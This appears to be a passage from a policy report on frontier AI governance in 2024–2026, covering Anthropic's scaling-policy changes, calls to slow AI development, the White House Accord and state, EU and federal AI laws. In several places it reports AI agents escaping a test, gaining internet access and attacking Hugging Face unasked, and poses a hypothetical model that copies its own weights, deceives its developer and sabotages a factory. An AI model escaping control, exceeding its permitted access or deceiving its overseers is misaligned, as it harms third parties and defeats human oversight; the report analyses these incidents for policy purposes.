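Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's old escape clause started with strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones. Its new clauses start with weaker safeguards and require stronger ones only if others have them or Anthropic has a clear lead. Suppose three developers would each accept strict safeguards if sure that the others had them. If they start strict and loosen only on evidence that a rival is lax, all three can stay strict. With the same preferences, all three can stay lax if they start lax and tighten only on strong evidence that both rivals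 are strict. However, starting strict doesn't help for long if one lax release lets everyone else loosen.

Anthropic later became more open to pausing. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other situations, and in version 3.4, from July, it said it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and then carrying on. Its other changes that spring and summer were mixed. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and guaranteed them to only 200 employees.

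### The call to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive joined them on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed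 in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

- each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress;
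- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

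A chief executive can easily support a slowdown in public, but OpenAI also stopped some of its work. Axios reported that on 18 August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then resumed frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The September pause shows that a leading developer will stop work to address a specific danger, but not that it will hold back for months because its rivals might do the same.

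### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, six days after the essay. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question opposed a formal exemption but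 welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026).

An antitrust exemption that let companies discuss when to release models could also let them agree to compete less and present it as a safety measure. But without one, legal uncertainty makes Anthropic's new clauses harder to use, because they require strong evidence about competitors' safeguards and the easiest way to get it is to talk to those competitors. Public reports and outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence without private talks. A statutory speed limit would largely avoid the problem, since companies can each obey a law without making an agreement with one another.

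### The White House Accord

The government's first response was voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, the signatories included the chip designer Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have

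- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend), and prevent unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Following the Accord could strengthen their governance, the area where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the typical safety framework and the best existing provisions. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or defines when it must stop. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were stronger in that respect because signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they couldn't keep below their own thresholds.

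The Accord imposes no legal requirements, though it leaves open writing its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team with direct access to the board might have made those warnings harder to dismiss, but if the board ignored them too, nobody outside the company could enforce the Accord.

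### Amodei's plan for legislation

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. In February Williams and Freund had argued that if Anthropic's problem was collective action, it should push harder for regulation by its own logic, and this plan went much further in that direction. It would require

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
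- testing by government agencies or organisations that they license;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model can help to improve future ones;
- a halt to training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the law wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they caused. Amodei continued to reject a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

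In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported much of the plan but thought it would gain far too little time. He estimated that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. He wanted American developers to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China they were serious.

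### What the delay cost and what it bought

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to at least January. It would wait longer if its progress on safety wasn't good enough by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had moved more than 100 technical staff from improving models' capabilities to safety work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay that day, proposing shared safety standards and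 limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic could lose much more time than everyone else gains, because research continues during the delay and competitors don't have to wait. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI research became automated, delaying that automation by about two weeks. Neither estimate measures how much safer the next model will be, which may depend more on the 100 reassigned staff than on the date.

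Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. If the delay turns out to have done Anthropic little harm, it is weaker evidence of how the company would act when restraint would hurt it more.

METR had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's help. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if overall progress doubled and AI had plausibly caused much of the increase. METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has met this threshold, because it covers a narrower set of tasks and uses a different baseline. But meeting it would make Anthropic's competitor-related promises to delay relevant, so how Anthropic measures progress could determine whether they ever apply.

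### Why restraint followed

Amodei's explanation is a *race to the top*, in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits this account, but companies could copy Anthropic's retreat in the same way.

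Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also speeds up the race it is meant to make safer, since Amodei admits that it works best for the company in front. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that getting other companies to match its safety is worth getting them to match its speed too. He also notes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

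Several other explanations could account for the restraint of late 2026.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | OpenAI paused after a model reached the internet, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in September | Companies go on slowing down after a long period without incidents |
| Public opinion | Voters showed in the midterms that they were unhappy about AI | Companies accept costly delays that the public never hears about |
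| Expected laws | Democrats, who want AI legislation, take over Congress in January | Restraint lasts after Congress fails to pass a law |
| Commercial position | Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown | Anthropic extends its delay after a rival overtakes it |

The evidence about voters and Congress comes from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The election result can't explain Amodei's September essay, which came before it, although he may have expected Democrats to win. Incidents also explain only part of what happened. Amodei had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down at all, but he said that no particular incident prompted the November delay.

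Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and Trent compared the proposal to a moat that protects established companies. In the race model, a company with a larger lead can also take more precautions without falling behind, so either commercial advantage or honest concern could lead it to propose slowing down. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain this way, since Karpf thought it was losing to Anthropic. OpenAI paused twice, and Altman said it would postpone going public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

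Comparing companies would help separate these explanations. Google, Meta and xAI face the same voters and the same Congress as Anthropic, so if they don't slow down, public opinion and expected laws can't be the full explanation. Embedded evaluators could also use internal records to find out whether Anthropic had been ready to start in November, or whether a shortage of chips or unfinished research would have delayed it anyway.

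January will be a harder test if Anthropic's safety work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model. The original 2023 policy would have required a pause if safeguards were missing, except in an extreme emergency. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would only have to consider pausing if neither of the competitor-related promises applied.

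## Case histories of laws: vetoed, repealed, delayed or rewritten

Governments can require what developers no longer promise, but they also reverse their decisions, often before a rule takes effect. Five prominent attempts to regulate AI between 2023 and 2026 ended in a veto, a repeal, a delay or a weaker text. Colorado's law went through most of these in turn.

| Mechanism | Case | Main loss | What remained or followed |
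|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; outside audits | A disclosure law, SB 53, a year later |
| Repeal | US Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Duty to report training plans and test results to the government | Its computing threshold, which New York's law also uses |
| Delay | Colorado's AI Act, August 2025 | Five months of protection | The full text |
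| Delay | The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, July 2026 | 12 to 16 months of protection, and more for systems already on sale | Most of the duties, with new dates |
| Non-enforcement | Colorado's AI Act, spring 2026 | Any prospect of penalties that summer | The text, for a few more weeks |
| Narrowing | Colorado's AI Act, May 2026 | Duty to prevent discrimination | Notices, explanations and human review |
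| Narrowing | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 to March 2026 | Ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models; larger fines | Published safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports |

### California's veto and its successor

Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have banned commercial or public use of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an independent audit every year from 2026.

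Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to regulating models by their cost and computing power. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". He also thought it too strict on large models doing trivial work, because it ignored whether they were used in risky settings or for important decisions. But he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

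Exactly a year later, SB 53 became law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report violations, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Fines go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). An earlier version also required annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*. The final law doesn't require these audits or ban dangerous releases.

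Newsom's stated reasons don't explain this pattern very well. He had objected to selecting models by the computing used to train them, yet SB 53 also selects them that way, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. SB 53 mainly dropped the state's power to stop a release, which he had not singled out for criticism. His reasons may still have been sincere, since he had asked for rules based on evidence, and a law that collects safety frameworks and incident reports could supply some of that evidence.

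In a statement on the California State Senate website, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a missed opportunity. He also said the debate had forced the major laboratories to be specific about their protections, so the bill may have had some effect despite the veto.

### An executive order with no law behind it

In his message, Newsom cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing on national security risks. Less than four months later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review their actions under the order and undo any that conflicted with his new policy.

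This ended the order's reporting requirement. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it. A finished rule would have taken longer to repeal, because an agency generally has to publish a proposal and consider comments first. In Tsebelis's terms, an executive order has a single veto player, so a change of president can end the protection it provides.

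The state laws that followed partly replace the order. They require developers to publish safety information that the order only required them to send to the government. But they don't give federal agencies the advance notice of large training runs that the order was meant to provide.

### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and it required companies to prevent "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from discriminating. Companies would also have needed risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

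Opponents of Colorado's AI Act thought it would cost too much. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the Act in court, as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws.

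A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI Act on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also confirmed he wouldn't enforce the Act that summer while a replacement was pending. No court had ruled on the suits over the Act when the state rewrote it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is consistent with the April order if the order only paused enforcement and didn't decide whether the Act was lawful.

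Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and completed its passage on 12 May. The vote was 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 Act and its replacement in the Senate. The votes show that hardly any legislators still wanted to defend the original, but not whether the lawsuits or the years of negotiation had persuaded them to replace it.

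The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, that person can get an explanation within 30 days, correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. But companies no longer have to look for bias before anyone is harmed. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give them 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

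The law adds rules for how courts should divide fault between a tool's developer and the company using it, which helps with the problem of many hands. It also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, according to Mondaq. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

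### Europe waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, either because of their use, such as hiring, or because they are safety components of products such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

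The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the lateness of both the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar explanation. This is a better reason than a general complaint about red tape, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has specified. However, European institutions and governments were responsible for much of the late preparation. The amendment requires the European Commission to have the supporting measures ready on time, but if they are late again, the argument for delay will be equally strong in 2027.

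The delay will also affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, it could still be selling that tool under the exemption in 2030.

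Some other changes reduce costs for small firms, which make up most European companies. All small and medium-sized businesses can now use a simpler quality management system previously limited to the very smallest. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding.

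The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. It also gave the EU's AI Office more power to investigate and fine companies, including when a developer builds a product on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the main changes. The amendment was therefore only partly a retreat, although its best-known part was one.

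### New York's bill and New York's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed to replace it with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, then signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The New York State Senate published both the original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the amending *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which together show what changed.

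| Subject | Bill as passed | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban, but developers must follow their own safety frameworks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for escapes and failed controls that show increased danger | Within 72 hours, but loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone |
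| Use inside the company | Mostly covered by the deployment ban | Regular summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security officials | A new office with power to make rules, which developers pay for |

Hochul's stated reason was poor drafting. She wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had similarly objected that the attorney general would have enormous discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. These objections were reasonable, since the bill never defined "unreasonable" and a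 developer that guessed wrong could face a $10 million fine. But legislators could have defined the word instead of dropping the ban, and vague drafting doesn't explain why the fines fell by 90%.

Uniformity was another reason. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce the patchwork of rules in the absence of a federal law. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, published by Transformer, quotes an anonymous source who said SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" but would become the ceiling.

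New York's RAISE Act did not quite become a copy of California's AI safety law. Governor Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto if she couldn't have California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators still won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and got a new office with broader authority than California's regulators have. They also made developers describe their precautions in more detail. But they lost the computing-cost test for deciding which developers the law covers. The revenue test that replaced it leaves out companies that live on investors' money, and it may leave out Chinese developers with low sales. Uncovered developers like these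 could account for most of the remaining risk.

The narrower definition of an incident could also reduce what companies must report. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, with no reported injuries. Neither version of the RAISE Act was in force, but the bill as passed would probably have required a report, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that showed increased danger. Under the amended law, OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls.

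### Audits and bans that came later

Audit requirements have been the hardest to pass. They fell with California's SB 1047 and were then removed from a version of SB 53, and the final RAISE Act also lacks them, as MultiState notes. In July 2026, however, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have. They may also help people outside Illinois, since a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for one state.

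The same Omnibus that delayed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps designed to make such images, and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, unless that system's provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

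That second part resembles what California and New York gave up, because it keeps a product off the market if its safeguards aren't good enough. "Reasonable and adequate" is hardly more precise than "unreasonable risk", although the EU explains at some length which safeguards would count. Vague wording therefore can't be the whole reason bans on dangerous frontier models failed. Nudification apps already had identifiable victims and few people would defend them, whereas a frontier-model catastrophe has no victims yet, and the companies that would have to hold back a release are large and popular.

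### Erosion, or narrower rules for frontier developers

None of these places replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one for frontier developers, although the dates fit that pattern fairly well. New frontier laws arrived in California, New York and Illinois while Colorado and the EU were cutting back or delaying broader rules. But Colorado's narrower law still covers ordinary uses of AI and has no special rules for frontier developers. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were about frontier developers from the start, and they changed from barring a company from releasing a dangerous model to requiring it to publish how it handles danger.

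Whether these outcomes count as erosion depends on the starting point. SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, but that bill never became law and California had no comparable frontier law before SB 53, so the state's protection increased. New York is similar, because Hochul and the legislature had agreed to the rewrite by the time she signed the original. Colorado replaced a law it had already adopted with a less protective one. The EU weakened its law mainly by postponing it, so how much protection it lost depends on whether the new dates hold.

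Of the five cases, only the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed a major rule already in effect. In the other four, governments rejected, rewrote or postponed the main duties before they started. A law seems most vulnerable before it applies, because companies can already see what compliance will cost them, but nobody can yet point to an accident that the law prevented.

Disclosure laws could also become stronger over time. From 2028, New York's new office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. If incident reports show that developers keep releasing models they can't control, legislators will have better evidence for a ban than they had in 2025. But developers only have to report incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

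### The problem with choosing reversals

These five cases are well known partly because something went wrong with them, so they can't show how often AI laws fail. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Those bills dealt with specific, known risks and wouldn't have replaced SB 1047, but a history of reversals would leave them out.

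Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to find causes. Industry opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but OpenAI also opposed SB 53, which passed. To learn whether opposition makes a law more likely to fail, researchers would have to compare laws that faced opposition with laws that didn't, including those that survived. The lesson of a case also depends on when its history ends. In December 2024 the history of SB 1047 was one of defeat, but two years later three states had frontier AI laws.

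Rost (2026) selected cases more carefully in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six AI governance arrangements. Rost set the criteria before assessing the arrangements and chose ones that differed in features such as the level of government and the type of rule. Even so, Rost concluded that six cases could suggest patterns but not establish what caused them.

A better test would start with laws whose fate is still unknown. New York's law and Colorado's replacement both take effect on 1 January 2027. The first group of European high-risk duties follows that December, and the second in August 2028. Illinois's audits also begin in 2028. Researchers could record now what each law requires, then check whether it starts on time, whether its duties have changed, and whether anyone enforces it.

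## Comparing jurisdictions: differing rules, preemption and relocation

Laws can leave gaps between jurisdictions even when they take effect on time. A gap matters most when a dangerous developer can use it, because a single developer the laws don't cover can account for most of the risk. Differing rules also take up careful developers' time and money, which is the main argument for replacing state AI laws with one federal law.

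### Six sets of duties

The table covers the largest developers as of December 2026, including duties that start later.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What they must publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Largest fines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model | 15 days | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
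| New York (RAISE Act) | Same | Same | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Same | Same, plus audit results | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU (AI Act and code of practice) | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
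| UK | No law specific to frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | None specific to AI | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | None specific to AI | No date set |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Labels on AI-generated content | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents of any kind | Government security assessment of services that could sway public opinion | Set by cybersecurity and data laws | August 2023 |

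The EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents come from its code of practice, so they bind only the companies that signed it. The AI Act itself requires other developers to report such incidents "without undue delay". China's rules mainly govern the content a public service may produce, and they don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Britain may not have a frontier law for some time. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

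The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires every developer of a frontier model to report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from developers with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would break the law if it failed to report an incident, but it would face no fine under the Act.

Lawyers disagree about how fragmented the American rules are. Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's law as another unique state standard, largely because of its 72-hour deadline. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice. The way to settle this is to compare what each law would require a developer to do after an accident.

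### One incident under six sets of rules

Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday in 2028, a large Californian developer discovers that one of its models has copied its own weights to a rented server and shut down a toy factory in Germany. The model is on sale in the United States and Europe. The damage comes to $20 million and nobody is hurt. In a second version, a machine restarts unexpectedly and kills a worker.

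| Rules | Nobody is hurt | A worker dies |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe | Within 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Same as California | By 9 a.m. on Thursday |
| EU code of practice | By Saturday, because the model copied its weights | By Saturday for the copying; within 10 days for the death |
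| UK | No duty specific to AI | No duty specific to AI |
| China | No duty, if the developer has no service or network there | No duty, if the developer has no service or network there |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress | By 9 a.m. on Thursday | By 9 a.m. on Thursday |

When the worker dies, the developer has to send much the same facts to three states and the EU. These duties don't conflict, because a full report to everyone by Thursday morning would meet every deadline in the table. If the copied model might cause another death, the states also require a warning to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

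Under the state laws, stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if they cause death or injury, and $20 million in damage is far below the laws' $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. The exception for deception might apply, since a model would often have to mislead its developer to escape. But the developer is the first to judge whether that happened and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close this gap by making any loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights reportable.

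Both versions of the Act also lack a requirement to warn other developers about reported incidents. New York keeps the reports confidential, though its officials may pass them to other government bodies. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records in 2026, which a confidential report to New York would not have done.

### From a moratorium to a floor

Attempts to override state AI laws have become much narrower since 2025. That year the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. President Trump then tried to override state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws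 ineligible for some federal broadband money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the proposed statement, federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had replaced that Act seven weeks earlier. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state laws. An executive order can withhold some grants or direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but judges decide whether the law stands.

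Congress does have that power. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities, the Institute for Law & AI reports. Some conservatives also objected to overriding the states. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

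Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of the clause, though those states could argue that the word "new" spares the duties their laws already impose.

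On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was not yet available.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The July bill would require more of developers than the state laws it would displace. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish safety frameworks and pass annual audits. The spending test covers companies that rely on investors' money, which New York's revenue test mostly excludes. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

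The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and to report at least every six months. This resembles the regulatory markets that Bova and colleagues modelled. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to be poorly protected, which fits their advice to penalise private regulators for what they miss. But developers would choose which licensed organisation to hire, so they could look for a lenient one, and injured people could sue an organisation only for wilful misconduct.

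The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give state officials no comparable power.

One clause could weaken the Act over time because it would let officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them.

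### The case for a floor and the case for a ceiling

Suppose a federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours. If the law sets a *floor*, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but still allow a state to require reports within 24 hours. If it sets a *ceiling*, it would override both the 15-day and the 24-hour deadlines.

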